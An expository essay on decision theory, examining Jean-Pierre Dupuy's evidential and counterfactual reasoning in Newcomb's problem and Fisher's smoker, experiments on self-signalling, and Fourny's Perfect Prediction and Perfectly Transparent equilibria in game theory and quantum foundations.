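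Max Weber also thought that diligence freed believers from the fear of damnation. Work causes this relief in the Calvinist's own lifetime, so causal decision theory (CDT), which counts only an act's effects, could also recommend work if he values peace of mind more than parties. To test EDT against CDT, we have to ignore the relief and suppose that he works only in order to be among the saved. The relief is also odd, since diligence can hardly reassure a man who knows he is being diligent in order to feel reassured.

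### Fisher's smoker

In the late 1950s the British statistician Ronald Fisher doubted that smoking caused lung cancer. He suggested that some people might inherit both a taste for tobacco and a tendency to develop the disease. Fisher was wrong, but philosophers have kept his hypothesis as a thought experiment because it puts a gene in the place of God or the predictor.

Suppose the hypothesis is true and smoking itself does no harm. Everybody with the gene gets cancer, and nobody else does. Smoking is worth 5 points to a person who enjoys it, and cancer costs her 100. Out of 1,000 people, the numbers are these:

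| | Smoke | Abstain |
|---|---|---|
| Carry the gene | 160 | 40 |
| Do not carry it | 160 | 640 |

Half of the 320 smokers carry the gene, but only 40 of the 680 abstainers do, or about 6 per cent. A woman who knows these figures and nothing else about herself would work out the following values:

EDT, smoking: 5 − (160/320) × 100 = −45

EDT, abstaining: −(40/680) × 100 ≈ −5.9

CDT, smoking: 5 − (200/1,000) × 100 = −15

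CDT, abstaining: −(200/1,000) × 100 = −20

Under EDT she should abstain, and under CDT she should smoke. CDT uses the same probability of the gene for both acts, so smoking comes out 5 points ahead whatever that probability is. The 40 abstainers who carry the gene gave up a pleasure and got cancer anyway, and the 640 who do not carry it were never in danger. Even many one-boxers agree with CDT here, so the example is a standard objection to EDT.

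### Dupuy's two answers

In *Temps et rationalité*, Dupuy instead defended the evidential choice in common-cause cases as rational, and he named both Fisher's smoker and what he called Max Weber's paradox. He did so even though this way of choosing has the two traits he had found in weakness of will and the sunk cost fallacy, a supposed power over the past and a habit of watching oneself from outside. The Calvinist shows both. He acts as if working hard today could make it the case that God chose him, and he treats his own diligence as a clue to what kind of man he is, as a neighbour would.

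Dupuy gave the opposite answer in 2018, in his article on big data. He writes that we must not smoke if smoking causes cancer, but that if a gene causes both smoking and cancer, "there is no reason to quit", even for people who do not know whether they carry it. He supports this with the sure-thing principle, an axiom of the American statistician Leonard Savage. It says that if you prefer *p* to *q* when the world is in state *X*, and also when it is not, you must prefer *p* to *q* when you do not know whether it is in *X*. The smoker would rather smoke whether or not she has the gene, so she should smoke.

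This is the two-boxer's dominance argument, except that the fact already settled is whether the smoker has the gene, not whether the million is in the box. A person who applies the principle to the boxes in the same way will take both. Dupuy therefore needs a reason to apply it to the smoker but not to the boxes, and the 2018 article does not give one.

Dupuy's argument in the 2018 passage depends on the verdict that evidential reasoning gets the smoking case wrong. He is therefore not just reporting textbook doctrine, even though the article is about data and not decision theory. He is attacking people who say that, with enough data, correlations can replace causes. He answers that a correlation between smoking and cancer does not tell you what to do, because you should quit if smoking causes cancer but need not if a gene causes both. An evidential reasoner who knew only the correlation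 would quit in both cases, so the example would fail if Dupuy still thought her rational.

Separating rationality from ethics does not help Dupuy either. He says the smoker's case concerns rationality alone, then turns to ethics, where correlations might count for more. But in 1994 he defended the evidential choice as rational.

His 1992 chapter suggests another way out, since it paired two pictures of time with two kinds of rationality. Perhaps the smoker has no reason to quit if she reasons in occurring time, with the past fixed, but has one if she reasons in projected time. That would be consistent, but she would still need to know which way to reason, and the later article does not suggest that there is more than one. The two texts contradict each other about the smoker. The 2018 answer fits the rest of his theory better, for a reason explained after the defense of EDT.

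### Good news and self-knowledge

Lewis charged evidential reasoners with managing the news, that is, arranging to receive good evidence instead of bringing about good results. Jeffrey saw no difference between the two for someone who is deciding. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* quotes his remark in *The Logic of Decision* that there is no point in asking whether an agent prefers an act as news or as an act, "for he makes the news."

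James Joyce, a causal decision theorist, distinguishes auspicious acts from efficacious ones. An act is auspicious if learning of it would be good news, and efficacious if it helps to bring about something good. A two-boxer can admit that one-boxing is more auspicious. He feels torn because the more auspicious act is not the more efficacious one, but Joyce thinks he should always choose the more efficacious act.

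One can accept Joyce's distinction but deny that it makes a difference to the smoker. A feverish man who puts his thermometer in cold water takes no comfort from the low reading, because he knows why it is low. If signs that we produce on purpose generally stop being evidence once we know how we produced them, a clear-headed evidential reasoner will not manage the news, because she knows that the news would be worthless.

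Ellery Eells, an American philosopher, developed this into a defence of EDT in 1982. The gene would most naturally make people smoke through their beliefs and desires. Suppose it gives all its carriers a craving, which a quarter of non-carriers also have. Four out of five people with the craving smoke, whether or not they carry the gene, and nobody else smokes. All the figures in the table above stay the same. Of the 400 people with the craving, 200 carry the gene. The 320 who smoke include 160 carriers, and the 80 who abstain include 40.

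A woman who notices her craving therefore knows that her chance of carrying the gene is one half, whether or not she smokes. Smoking is now worth −45 to her and abstaining −50, so EDT recommends smoking. Statisticians say that the craving screens off the act from the gene, which means that once you know about the craving, the act gives you no further information about the gene. Philosophers call the argument the tickle defence, after the idea that the gene might be felt as a sort of tickle.

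Whether a person's choice to smoke gives her evidence about her genes depends on how well she knows herself. A gene might influence her without her awareness, or only in the last moment before she reaches for the packet. Eells answered that a person who pays attention while she deliberates will learn from her own inclinations, so that by the time she decides, the act will give her little further evidence. Lewis objected that a theory of rational choice should also advise people who are unsure of their own minds, and for them the act is still correlated with the gene.

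The defence may also apply too widely. If self-knowledge screened off the choice from the prediction in Newcomb's problem, EDT would recommend taking both boxes. Eells welcomed this result, but it would mean that Dupuy could no longer use EDT to support taking one box.

Arif Ahmed, who argued for one box in the *Guardian*, argues against this extension. In *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) he appeals to self-knowledge in the realistic medical cases but not in Newcomb's problem. Newcomb's predictor is supposed to be accurate about people who know the same things about themselves as you know about yourself. If it is, introspection does not break the correlation between your choice and the prediction. If it isn't, the case is not Newcomb's, and an evidential reasoner may take both boxes. EDT then gives the common-sense answer about the smoker and still recommends taking one box in Newcomb's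 problem, which Ahmed also thinks is right.

He also turns the attack on CDT with a bet about the past. Suppose that your actions are determined, and let *P* be the claim that the past was such as to cause you to take Bet 2 now. You must take one of two bets:

| | *P* is true | *P* is false |
|---|---|---|
| Bet 1 | You win $10 | You lose $1 |
| Bet 2 | You win $1 | You lose $10 |

Bet 1 is better in both columns, and you cannot causally affect whether *P* is true, so under CDT you should take Bet 1. But if you take Bet 1, *P* is false and you are certain to lose a dollar. Under EDT you should take Bet 2, which makes *P* certain, and you win a dollar. The case needs no predictor, and the correlation between your act and *P* is perfect. A defender of CDT can say that somebody who is sure her act is determined has no real choice, or can amend the theory, but both are concessions. Ahmed's case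 is also useful to Dupuy, since the causal reasoner goes wrong by comparing outcomes that are impossible given her act.

### Where Dupuy parts company with EDT

When the prediction is unknown, Dupuy and EDT both recommend taking one box in Newcomb's problem, but for different reasons. An evidential reasoner asks how likely the million is, given that she takes one box. This conditional probability describes what she should expect in the actual world once she learns what she does. Dupuy asks a counterfactual question: whether the million would have been there if she had chosen otherwise.

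The two questions have matching answers if the predictor is essential, meaning that he would have been right whichever choice you made. In the smoker's case, the answers differ. Learning that a stranger abstains makes it much less likely that he carries the gene, but it does not follow that a smoker who carries the gene would have lacked it if she had abstained. She could have resisted the craving, as 40 carriers do, and she would have got cancer like them.

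The table compares the three ways of choosing for people who know nothing about their own leanings beyond the statistics. It leaves out the Calvinist's relief from fear.

| | CDT | EDT | Dupuy's counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem, essential predictor | Both boxes | One box | One box |
| Fisher's smoker | Smoke | Abstain | Smoke |
| Calvinist, if the elect cannot fail to work and nobody else can | Party | Work | Work |
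| Calvinist, if grace only makes work more likely | Party | Work | Party |

On this reading, Dupuy's own theory requires the answer he gave in 2018, and his 1994 defence of evidential choice was too broad. That defence works for a Calvinist who believes that grace infallibly shows itself in work, but not for one who believes that an idle man may still be saved. To keep this position, Dupuy must reject the claim, made in his paper with Fourny and Reiche, that counterfactual dependence is the same as statistical dependence. If they were the same, the smoker would have a reason not to smoke.

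Whether "had I acted otherwise, the past would have been different" is true depends on how tightly a common cause fixes the act, not on whether the case has a common cause or a predictor. Viger, Hoefer and Viger defend one-boxing by finding a common cause in Newcomb's problem. They argue that a rational person's mental states cohere over time, so that a decision is like a golf swing, which needs a follow-through after the ball has gone. On their view, the coherent psychology that the predictor reads also produces the choice. If Fisher's gene made every carrier smoke, however she deliberated, and nobody else ever smoked, then "had I abstained, I would not have had the gene" would be about as plausible as the one-boxer's claim about the million. The gene as described does not fix the act this tightly, so the counterfactual is false.

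EDT has an advantage over Dupuy's argument when the predictor is imperfect, because it assigns a value to each act at every level of accuracy. Dupuy's argument is about perfect prediction, and he would need a probability for each backtracking counterfactual to apply it to a predictor who is right 60 times in 100. The two also differ when the chooser already knows the prediction, because an evidential reasoner then learns nothing about it from her act.

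### What people do with signs

Psychologists have tested whether people act to produce good signs. Quattrone and Tversky (1984), in *Causal versus diagnostic contingencies*, had 38 undergraduates hold a forearm in a chest of circulating cold water for as long as they could stand it, then exercise, then do it again. According to Wikisum's *Quattrone and Tversky*, a set of old student notes on the paper, the students exercised on a bicycle and heard a cover story about two types of heart, one of which meant a shorter life. Some were told that people with long life expectancy tolerate cold better after exercise, and others that they tolerate it worse. The students' tolerance changed in whichever direction they had been told was a sign of long life.

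Holding an arm in cold water does not make the heart healthier, so these students behaved like Fisher's abstainer. Most of them denied having tried to change their tolerance. Quattrone and Tversky inferred that many believed they had not tried, but also unconsciously believed that they had. Mele (1997), in *Real self-deception*, agrees that they were trying but argues that the unconscious belief isn't needed to explain what they did. It is enough that they wanted a healthy heart and believed that a change in tolerance would be evidence of one. He compares them to a woman who goes to law school because she wants her parents' love, while sincerely thinking that she only wants to be a lawyer.

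The dispute bears on the tickle defence. A student who knew that she was keeping her arm in the water to look healthy would be in the position of the man with the thermometer. The sign kept its value for the deniers only because they did not recognise what they were doing. Sloman, Fernbach and Hagmayer, in *Self-deception requires vagueness*, report four experiments that fit this explanation. Their participants tracked dots on a screen after hearing that speed was a sign of high or of low intelligence. They deceived themselves when the feedback on their speed was vague, but not when it was exact. The experiments show people watching themselves from outside, as Dupuy says, but these people could not have kept doing so if they had looked closely. This is little support for the rationality of his Calvinist.

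Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky looked for the same kind of thinking in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players choose separately whether to cooperate or compete. In their version, each player got 75 points if both cooperated and 30 if both competed. If only one competed, that player got 85 and the other 25. Competing is better whatever the other player does, but two competitors do worse than two cooperators. Eighty students played a series of such games, each time against a different person, and sometimes learned the other player's choice before making their own.

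*Thinking through uncertainty* (1992) reports that students cooperated 3 per cent of the time when they knew the other player had competed, 16 per cent when they knew the other player had cooperated, and 37 per cent when they did not know. Many students would compete whichever choice they knew the other player had made, but cooperated when they did not know the choice. They violated the sure-thing principle, the axiom Dupuy relies on in 2018.

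EDT would predict something like this, because your cooperating is a sign that someone like you will cooperate too, but only until you know what she did. Shafir and Tversky instead explain it by people's failure to think through each possibility in turn. Their companion paper, *The Disjunction Effect in Choice under Uncertainty*, supports this explanation. Students imagined that they had just taken a hard exam and could buy a cheap holiday in Hawaii. Of those told to imagine they had passed, 54 per cent would buy it, as would 57 per cent of those told to imagine they had failed. Only 32 per cent would buy it while the result was unknown. Buying a holiday is not a sign of having passed or failed, so evidential reasoning cannot explain the drop. A student who has passed wants to celebrate and one who has failed wants consolation, but one who does not know the result has no clear reason to go.

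Shafir and Tversky also gave 40 people a version of Newcomb's problem in which a fictitious computer program predicted their choices from a database of earlier ones. Of the 40, 26 took one box and 14 took both. Since the program plainly could not see the future, Shafir and Tversky attributed the one-boxers' choice to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they could influence the outcome, though they don't believe they can. Dupuy would describe the same people as accepting a dependence that is not causal. The experiment does not show which description is right, because people would take one box in either case.

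Later results suggest that the one-boxing majority is less solid than it looks. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* describes a game show in which the contestant can take or refuse 1,000 dollars, and a million may already be in her bank account, depending on a machine's prediction. Refusing corresponds to one-boxing. In the first experiment, 84 of 99 participants refused (84.8 per cent). The second added a statement that the machine based its prediction on information collected before the show, and asked participants to work out what they would receive if the prediction was right and if it was wrong. In that experiment, 61 of 92 took the money (66.3 per cent), although the machine had made two million predictions without a mistake.

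The researchers think the extra questions caused most of the change by making people notice that the million was already either there or not. But they also changed the recruitment platform, and in each experiment they excluded more than two-thirds of the participants for failing checks, so the cause is uncertain. Still, a preference that reverses under such small alterations is weak evidence for any theory, including Dupuy's.

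The participants' answers did not support Joyce either. If two-boxers rely on his distinction, they should prefer to learn the next morning that they had refused the 1,000 dollars, since the million would then almost certainly be in the bank. Of the 61 people who took the 1,000 dollars in the second experiment, 56 preferred to learn that they had taken it.

### One driver among millions

In the 2018 article, Dupuy uses the smoker to introduce a question about ethics. He quotes Jean-Paul Sartre, who wrote in 1946 that people should always ask what would happen if everyone did what they are doing, and that only bad faith lets them avoid the question. He sets this beside Kant's demand that you act only on a maxim you could will as a universal law. Turning to global warming, he suggests that a person who leaves her car at home for a trip across town is acting in the full sense of starting something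 new, not merely abstaining. He asks whether the correlation between her conduct and that of millions of others gives her a reason to leave the car at home.

He sees two ways in which her conduct might be linked to that of others. People are less willing to respect a standard of decency when no one else does, so her example may directly influence them. The same factors also often drive both her and the others, so her actions are correlated with theirs, as in any common-cause case.

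A causal reasoner can count the influence of her example on others, however small, as a reason to act. It is harder to count a common cause of her decision and theirs as a reason. Suppose that, on deciding to leave her car at home, a driver rationally raises her estimate of the share of ten million other drivers doing the same by one in ten thousand. EDT would count 1,001 avoided trips in favour of her decision, while CDT would count one. But the tickle defence applies to her as it does to the smoker. If she knows that she is leaving the car because she read an article by Dupuy that morning, her decision is almost no evidence about drivers who did not read it.

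Dupuy's own counterfactual does not help her either, because it requires that the others would have driven if she had. Nobody thinks that one driver changing her mind goes with ten million others changing theirs. His daughter, who said it was not her fault if others copied her, could have said the same about people who would have scratched their names whatever she did.

Dupuy's appeal to Kant adds less than his wording suggests. He speaks of "non-causal counterfactual effects" that Kantian morality takes into account, as if imagining that everyone acts like me were a way of estimating what others will do. But Kant's test is whether I could will everyone to act on my maxim, and the answer is the same even if I am the only person on earth who obeys it. A correlation between my choice and other people's is therefore irrelevant to Kant's test, although it matters to an evidential reasoner as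 evidence of what they will do.

Quattrone and Tversky found that the evidential argument nevertheless influences people. They gave each of 315 students one of two theories about a coming election. According to Wikisum's notes, the students were to imagine supporting one of two parties with four million supporters each, in a country with four million independents. One theory was that the independents would decide the result, and the other was that the party whose supporters turned out in greater numbers would win. A single vote had the same causal effect under both theories, but only under the second could a student see her own voting as a sign that people like her would vote and win. Students who read that theory were more likely to say they would vote. A fair criticism in the notes is that the students only said what they would do in an imaginary election, which doesn't show that they would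 actually vote.

Such an illusion might be useful to a society that wanted people to vote or to drive less, but its usefulness would not make it a good reason, and Dupuy does not say that it is one. He grants that one may legitimately resist these arguments and, at least by default, keep to common-sense morality, in which duties not to harm come before duties to help and one owes more to relatives than to strangers. Sartre claims that each person legislates for all humanity. Dupuy replies that this is too much, and declines to take sides.

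## Games in which earlier players foresee later moves

The driver who leaves her car at home has no reason to think that millions of strangers would have driven if she had. Dupuy's counterfactual works better when somebody foresees a person's choice and reacts to it, as the predictor does in Newcomb's Problem. In his 2000 paper, Dupuy applied this idea to game theory, the mathematical study of decisions that affect other decision-makers. He conjectured that games between players who predict one another perfectly would always have exactly one solution, and that no player could do better than in that solution without another doing worse. Fourny and colleagues, including Dupuy, turned the conjecture into an exact theory. They call its solution the Perfect Prediction Equilibrium (PPE), the outcome that players still reach when all of them foresee it.

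### Whether to trust Mary

Their simplest example is the assurance game. Peter moves first and can trust Mary or refuse. If he trusts her, she can reciprocate or betray him. The game models an exchange in which one side delivers before the other pays.

| | Peter gets | Mary gets |
|---|---|---|
| Peter refuses | 0 | 0 |
| Peter trusts, Mary reciprocates | 1 | 1 |
| Peter trusts, Mary betrays | −1 | 2 |

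Game theorists usually solve such games by backward induction, starting with the last choice and working back to the first. If Mary gets to choose, she betrays Peter because she prefers 2 to 1. Peter foresees this and refuses because he prefers 0 to −1. Both get 0, although both could have had 1.

Mary reasons here like a two-boxer. By the time she chooses, Peter has trusted her, so she treats his trust as given and takes the extra point. A one-boxer in her place would see Peter as a predictor who trusts her only if he foresees that she will reciprocate, just as Newcomb's predictor puts the million in the box only if it foresees one-boxing. But Mary's temptation is stronger, because she can see that Peter has trusted her, while the person facing the boxes cannot see whether the million is there.

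### Predictions that defeat themselves

Suppose that Peter and Mary both know in advance how the game will end, and would have known it if the ending had been different. Some endings could not survive this knowledge, because a player who foresaw them would prevent them. The players need a fixed point, a prediction that comes true once people have reacted to it. Fourny and colleagues find it by elimination, beginning at the first move and applying two principles:

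1. Discard an outcome if a player on the way to it, foreseeing it, would do better to make another move, whichever of the remaining outcomes that move led to.
2. If every remaining outcome of one move is better for the player than every remaining outcome of the others, the player makes that move.

In the assurance game, the first principle rules out Mary's betrayal. If the players foresaw it, Peter would refuse, because 0 is better than −1, and Mary would never get the chance to betray him. Fourny and colleagues compare this to the time traveller who kills his grandfather and so is never born to make the journey. Peter can now expect 0 if he refuses and 1 if he trusts Mary, so by the second principle he trusts her. Mary then reciprocates, since that is the only outcome left to her. This prediction is stable because Peter has no reason to refuse when he foresees it.

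The argument uses the claim that Peter would refuse if a betrayal were coming. This claim can be true even when no betrayal is coming and Peter never refuses.

The obvious objection is that once Peter has trusted Mary, she seems free to take the 2, since he cannot withdraw his trust and nobody will punish her. Fourny and colleagues reply that if she were to betray him, he would have foreseen it and refused to trust her, so she would never have had the choice. Betrayal is inconsistent with her having been trusted, so a player who reasons as a one-boxer does not allow herself to do it.

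Three claims cannot all be true: that Mary betrays Peter, that Peter foresaw what she would do, and that Peter acts in his own interest. Their reply depends on which one is rejected. Fourny and colleagues assume the last two and conclude that Mary does not betray him. An onlooker who saw her take the 2 would conclude that Peter had failed to foresee it. The reply therefore proves that betrayal cannot happen between perfect predictors, but it gives Mary no reason to cooperate if she doubts that Peter is one. In *Perfect Prediction in Normal Form*, Fourny (2017) accepts something close to this. He writes that a player who makes an eliminated move still has free will, but that her move would indicate that the theory's assumptions do not hold.

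### The money on the table

The advantage of foresight grows in longer games. In the take-or-leave game, a referee puts a dollar on the table, and Peter can take it and end the game or leave it. If he leaves it, the referee adds a dollar and Mary has the same choice, and so on up to a fixed number of dollars. Fourny and colleagues adjust the payoffs so that the player who does not take the pot also gets more as the game goes on, since their theory does not allow ties. With five dollars, the payoffs could be these:

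| The game ends when | Peter gets | Mary gets |
|---|---|---|
| Peter takes 1 dollar | 1 | 0 |
| Mary takes 2 dollars | 0 | 2 |
| Peter takes 3 dollars | 3 | 1 |
| Mary takes 4 dollars | 2 | 4 |
| Peter takes 5 dollars | 5 | 3 |

Backward induction starts with the last move, where Peter would take the five dollars. Foreseeing this, Mary would take four on the move before. By the same reasoning, Peter would take three before that, Mary would take two, and Peter therefore takes the first dollar. He gets one dollar and Mary gets nothing.

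Perfect predictors start with the first row. If they foresaw Mary taking two dollars, Peter would take the first dollar, making the prediction false. All the later outcomes give Peter at least $2, so he leaves the dollar, and Mary has to leave the two. When the pot reaches $3, the same reasoning rules out Mary's taking $4, since Peter would rather have $3 than $2. Both leave the money again, and Peter ends the game with $5 while Mary gets $3.

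Game theorists have long been uneasy about the first solution. If Peter does leave the first dollar, Mary has evidence that something in the argument is wrong, because according to backward induction a rational Peter who knew Mary to be rational would have taken it. Yet the argument for taking her two dollars relies on Peter's being rational at his next turn. Backward induction thus assumes that players are rational at turns that, by its own conclusion, rational players never reach. This is called the backward induction paradox. Fourny and colleagues cite the economist Philip Reny, who showed in 1992 that common knowledge of rationality is contradictory at every point of the take-or-leave game that the solution leaves unreached.

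They also cite a more practical version that Philip Pettit and Robert Sugden gave in 1989. If two people know exactly how many rounds of the prisoner's dilemma they will play, backward induction implies that they should defect in every round, however many there are. Over a thousand rounds, each would seem to do better by cooperating for as long as the other does.

Experts disagree about how serious the paradox is. Robert Aumann proved in 1995 that common knowledge of rationality leads to backward induction, and the philosopher Robert Stalnaker denied it. Joseph Halpern, a computer scientist, concluded in 2001 that both were right, because they had different interpretations of the conditional about what a rational player would do if the game reached a given point.

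Dupuy sees a Newcomb problem here. When Mary considers taking the two dollars, she assumes, as a two-boxer does, that the past is fixed, so Peter has left the first dollar whatever she does. But if Peter had foreseen that she would take the two dollars, he would not have left the first one. A player who gives up this assumption reasons only about the path the game will actually take, and never has to suppose that rational players have reached a point in the game that rational players cannot reach.

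This avoids the paradox, but the PPE consists of a single path, with no instructions for a player who is off it. If Peter made a mistake and Mary noticed, she could not use the theory to decide what to do next. She could use backward induction, even if the reasoning behind it is shaky.

### What the theorem guarantees, and to whom

In 2000, Dupuy conjectured that a solution of this kind exists, that it is unique, and that it is Pareto-optimal, meaning that no other outcome is better for one player without being worse for another. Fourny and colleagues proved all three conjectures for finite games without chance events in which the players take turns, see every earlier move, and are never indifferent between two outcomes.

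The proof begins with the outcome that the current player likes best. She can never discard it, because a player discards an outcome only for something certain to be better. So at least one outcome remains. Suppose that outcomes remained after two different moves. The first principle would already have removed the one she likes least, because everything left after the other move would be better for her. The remaining outcomes must therefore all follow a single move, which she makes. The same reasoning applies at each later turn until one outcome is left.

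To see that the equilibrium is Pareto optimal, suppose some discarded outcome were better for both players. The player who discarded it did so because she was sure of an even better outcome. The equilibrium is worse for her than the discarded outcome, so it could not be what she was sure of, and she would have discarded it too. This contradicts the fact that the equilibrium was never discarded.

Fourny and colleagues also give a quick way to find the solution. At each turn, the player chooses the move that can lead to her best remaining outcome. She then rules out every outcome that is worse for her than the best she could have had from any other move. In the assurance game, Peter's best outcome is 1 and his best alternative is 0, so he rules out −1. The theory thus gives the first player a lot of power, since Peter rules out outcomes before Mary can.

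To see how often the PPE differs from backward induction, they went through every game in which Peter either ends the game at once or passes it to Mary, who then picks one of two outcomes. If each player ranks the three outcomes, there are 18 such games. The two methods agree in 15. One of the other three has the same ranking of outcomes as the assurance game, but in the remaining two, Mary does worse under the PPE. One of these could be the story of a robbery:

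| | Peter gets | Mary gets |
|---|---|---|
| Peter leaves Mary alone | 1 | 2 |
| Peter threatens, Mary resists | 0 | 1 |
| Peter threatens, Mary gives in | 2 | 0 |

By backward induction, Mary would resist, so Peter leaves her alone. Under the PPE, a prediction that she will resist would make itself false, because Peter would then leave her alone and she would have nothing to resist. Peter therefore rules it out, compares a payoff of 2 for threatening her with 1 for leaving her alone, and threatens her. Mary gives in, although resisting would be better for her and worse for him. The outcome is Pareto-optimal, since any other would leave Peter worse off. Fourny and colleagues comment only that Peter's power to preempt is stronger here than Mary's inclination to deviate.

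This result suggests that the PPE is not simply one-boxing extended to games. A one-boxer compares what she would have had with each choice. If Mary were to resist, Peter would have foreseen it and left her alone, so she would have 2, whereas she has 0 if she gives in. A one-boxer would therefore resist. The PPE instead forbids any act that, if foreseen, would have kept her from facing the choice. The two rules agree in the assurance game, where a foreseen betrayal would have left Mary with 0 instead of 1, but they conflict in the robbery. One could answer that Peter has already threatened Mary, so it is too late for her to be left alone, but a two-boxer reasons the same way about an opaque box that is already empty.

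The difference also affects the ethics that Dupuy draws from the theory. According to Fourny, Dupuy proposes a maxim in the spirit of Kant, that one should never act in a way that would have been impossible had others anticipated it. The maxim forbids betrayal in the assurance game and self-defence in the robbery.

The psychologist Richard Shiffrin and his colleagues proposed a rival solution in 2009 that would avoid this. As Fourny describes it, their method starts from the result of backward induction and looks for outcomes that are better for both players, who can reconsider outcomes they have set aside. By that standard, Peter and Mary would cooperate rather than refuse in the assurance game, but Mary would have no reason to accept being robbed.

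### When nobody moves first

The theorem covers players who take turns, but in many games the players choose at the same time, without seeing each other's moves. The best known is the prisoner's dilemma. The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter argued for cooperation there in a 1983 *Scientific American* column, without mentioning prediction of the past. He wrote that if reasoning dictates an answer, all ideal reasoners will reach the same one. Two such reasoners will therefore either both cooperate or both defect, and since both prefer mutual cooperation, they cooperate. Hofstadter called this superrationality. Fourny stresses that it involves no telepathy, only the same logic applied to the same assumptions.

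His argument requires a symmetric game, in which the players could swap places without changing anything. Fourny, a computer scientist at ETH Zurich, set out to remove this requirement. He assumes that the players are rational and know one another's choices, and that this would still have been true if anyone had chosen differently. Each round of his method finds the payoff that each player can guarantee herself and discards every outcome that gives any player less than that. The next round repeats this with the remaining outcomes. If one outcome survives every round, he calls it the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium.

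In his version of the prisoner's dilemma, both players get 2 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets 0. Defecting guarantees at least 1, so the first round removes the two outcomes in which one player gets 0. With those outcomes gone, cooperating guarantees 2, so the second round removes joint defection, leaving only joint cooperation.

The method also works when the players are in different positions. In the next game, one player chooses a row and the other chooses a column. Each cell lists the row player's payoff first.

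| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 6, 8 | 1, 2 | 4, 4 |
| E | 3, 1 | 0, 7 | 2, 3 |
| F | 7, 0 | 8, 5 | 5, 6 |

Row F is the row player's best choice whichever column the other player chooses, so standard game theory predicts F. The column player's best reply is C, and the payoffs are 5 and 6. In Fourny's first round, the row player can guarantee 5 by choosing F, and the column player can guarantee 3 by choosing C. Only three outcomes give both players at least that much: D and A, F and B, and F and C. Once the others are eliminated, the row player can guarantee 6 by choosing D, and the column player can guarantee 8 by choosing A. Only D and A together give both players at least these amounts, and both do better than in the standard solution.

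Fourny proved that such an equilibrium is unique and Pareto-optimal if it exists, and that in symmetric games it is the same as Hofstadter's. The last result follows from the other two. If the players chose different strategies in equilibrium, swapping their strategies would produce a second equilibrium. Because the equilibrium is unique, they must choose the same strategy, and because it is Pareto-optimal, it must be the best outcome in which they do so.

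Fourny's equilibrium may not exist. In the game of chicken, two drivers speed towards each other. If both swerve, they get 2 each, and if both go straight, they crash and get 0. If only one swerves, that driver gets 1 and the other gets 3. Swerving guarantees at least 1, so the first round of elimination removes the crash. Going straight now guarantees 3, because the other driver cannot be going straight too. No outcome gives both drivers 3, so the second round removes all the remaining outcomes. Hofstadter's drivers would both swerve, but Fourny's would not, because each would know that the crash is impossible and prefer to go straight.

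Fourny says that his theory still gives a result in such cases, namely that no outcome can survive perfect foresight. That is true, but the drivers must still act, and the theory does not predict what they will do. His group tried 12 million games with three choices for each player, and about 3 million had no equilibrium. Outside games with turns, then, any equilibrium is still unique and Pareto optimal, but Dupuy's conjecture that a solution always exists is false.

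Halpern and Rafael Pass, another computer scientist, made more cautious assumptions about what they call translucent players. They too drop the assumption that the other player's move would have stayed the same, but they do not assume that anyone predicts perfectly. They assume only that if one player had acted differently, everyone would still believe the others to be rational. In the prisoner's dilemma, this allows both cooperation and defection. Dropping the assumption of fixed moves is therefore not enough to produce cooperation, which in Fourny's argument comes from perfect foresight.

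### From players to particles

Fourny (2019), *Perfect Prediction in Minkowski Spacetime*, extends the theory to games in which players see some earlier moves but not others. It places each decision at a point in the spacetime of special relativity. Two decisions count as successive if a signal could travel from one to the other, and as simultaneous if it could not. The equilibria for sequential and simultaneous games become special cases of a single equilibrium, which is again Pareto-optimal and unique if it exists.

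Fourny aims for a deterministic theory beneath quantum physics. John Bell showed in 1964 that if particles carry definite properties and no influence travels faster than light, certain correlations between distant measurements cannot exceed a limit. Quantum theory predicts correlations above that limit. Bell's result also assumes that experimenters choose what to measure independently of those properties. Fourny considers this the same assumption that standard game theory makes when it holds other players' moves fixed, and he drops it. *Spacetime games subsume causal contextuality scenarios* (Fourny 2024) shows that his games cover every case covered by another formal description of quantum experiments, as well as some it does not cover.

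Pauschitz, Moseley and Fourny (2026), in *Extending quantum theory with AI-assisted deterministic game theory*, simulate a standard test of Bell's limit as a game between the observers and the universe. Two observers each choose one of two measurements and get one of two results. A neural network supplies the payoffs, and the program solves for the game's equilibrium in each run, with a hidden variable that differs at random from run to run. Training adjusts the payoffs until the frequencies of the results closely match those of quantum theory. The trained model exceeds Bell's limit, although each run is deterministic.

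Training fitted the payoffs to the quantum frequencies, so the match shows that such games can represent the experiment, not that nature works this way. The model also began with a form of payoff inspired by Bell's own paper and varied only the angle between the two available measurements. Many physicists would reject the starting assumption anyway. Pauschitz and colleagues quote Alain Aspect, who performed famous tests of Bell's limit, as saying that he would give up physics if a conspiracy in the past fixed what experimenters chose to measure. They answer that their observers could have chosen otherwise, and that the prediction would then have been different. This is Dupuy's account of freedom. Success in physics would make it more respectable but would not show that Peter can foresee what Mary will do.

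### What the players have to believe

In *Kripke Semantics of the Perfectly Transparent Equilibrium* (2018), Fourny assumes that players know one another's choices in every possible world, including worlds in which somebody chooses differently. He calls this assumption "outrageously unrealistic". He also found that such players cannot be perfect logicians in all of those worlds. To work out what would have happened if she had defected, a player has to consider a situation that turns out to be impossible under the theory. Fourny therefore lets the players' reasoning weaken with each further "what if", until they reach worlds in which they regard anything as possible. He conjectures that nobody can have complete foresight, rationality and logical insight in all possible worlds. The outcomes that the theory rules out are therefore impossible only for players who reason deeply enough.

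Both he and Fourny and colleagues point out that players need not be perfect predictors, as long as they believe they are. Someone who thinks that everybody can read her intentions will be slower to betray people, whether or not she is right. Fourny suggests that the theory may therefore describe some honest people, and perhaps young children, who lie badly because they assume that others know what they know.

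Both players have to believe in perfect prediction, though. If only Mary believes in it, Peter refuses and she never gets to show her good faith. If only Peter believes in it, he trusts her and loses 1. Even a shared belief is fragile, since Mary could refute it by taking the 2.

According to Fourny and colleagues, two-boxers can use the theory without believing any of it. They can calculate the PPE, see that it leaves both players better off than they would otherwise be, and sign a contract to carry it out. This is sensible advice for Peter and Mary in the assurance game. But a contract works by penalizing betrayal, which is an ordinary causal effect, and Mary in the robbery case would not sign one.

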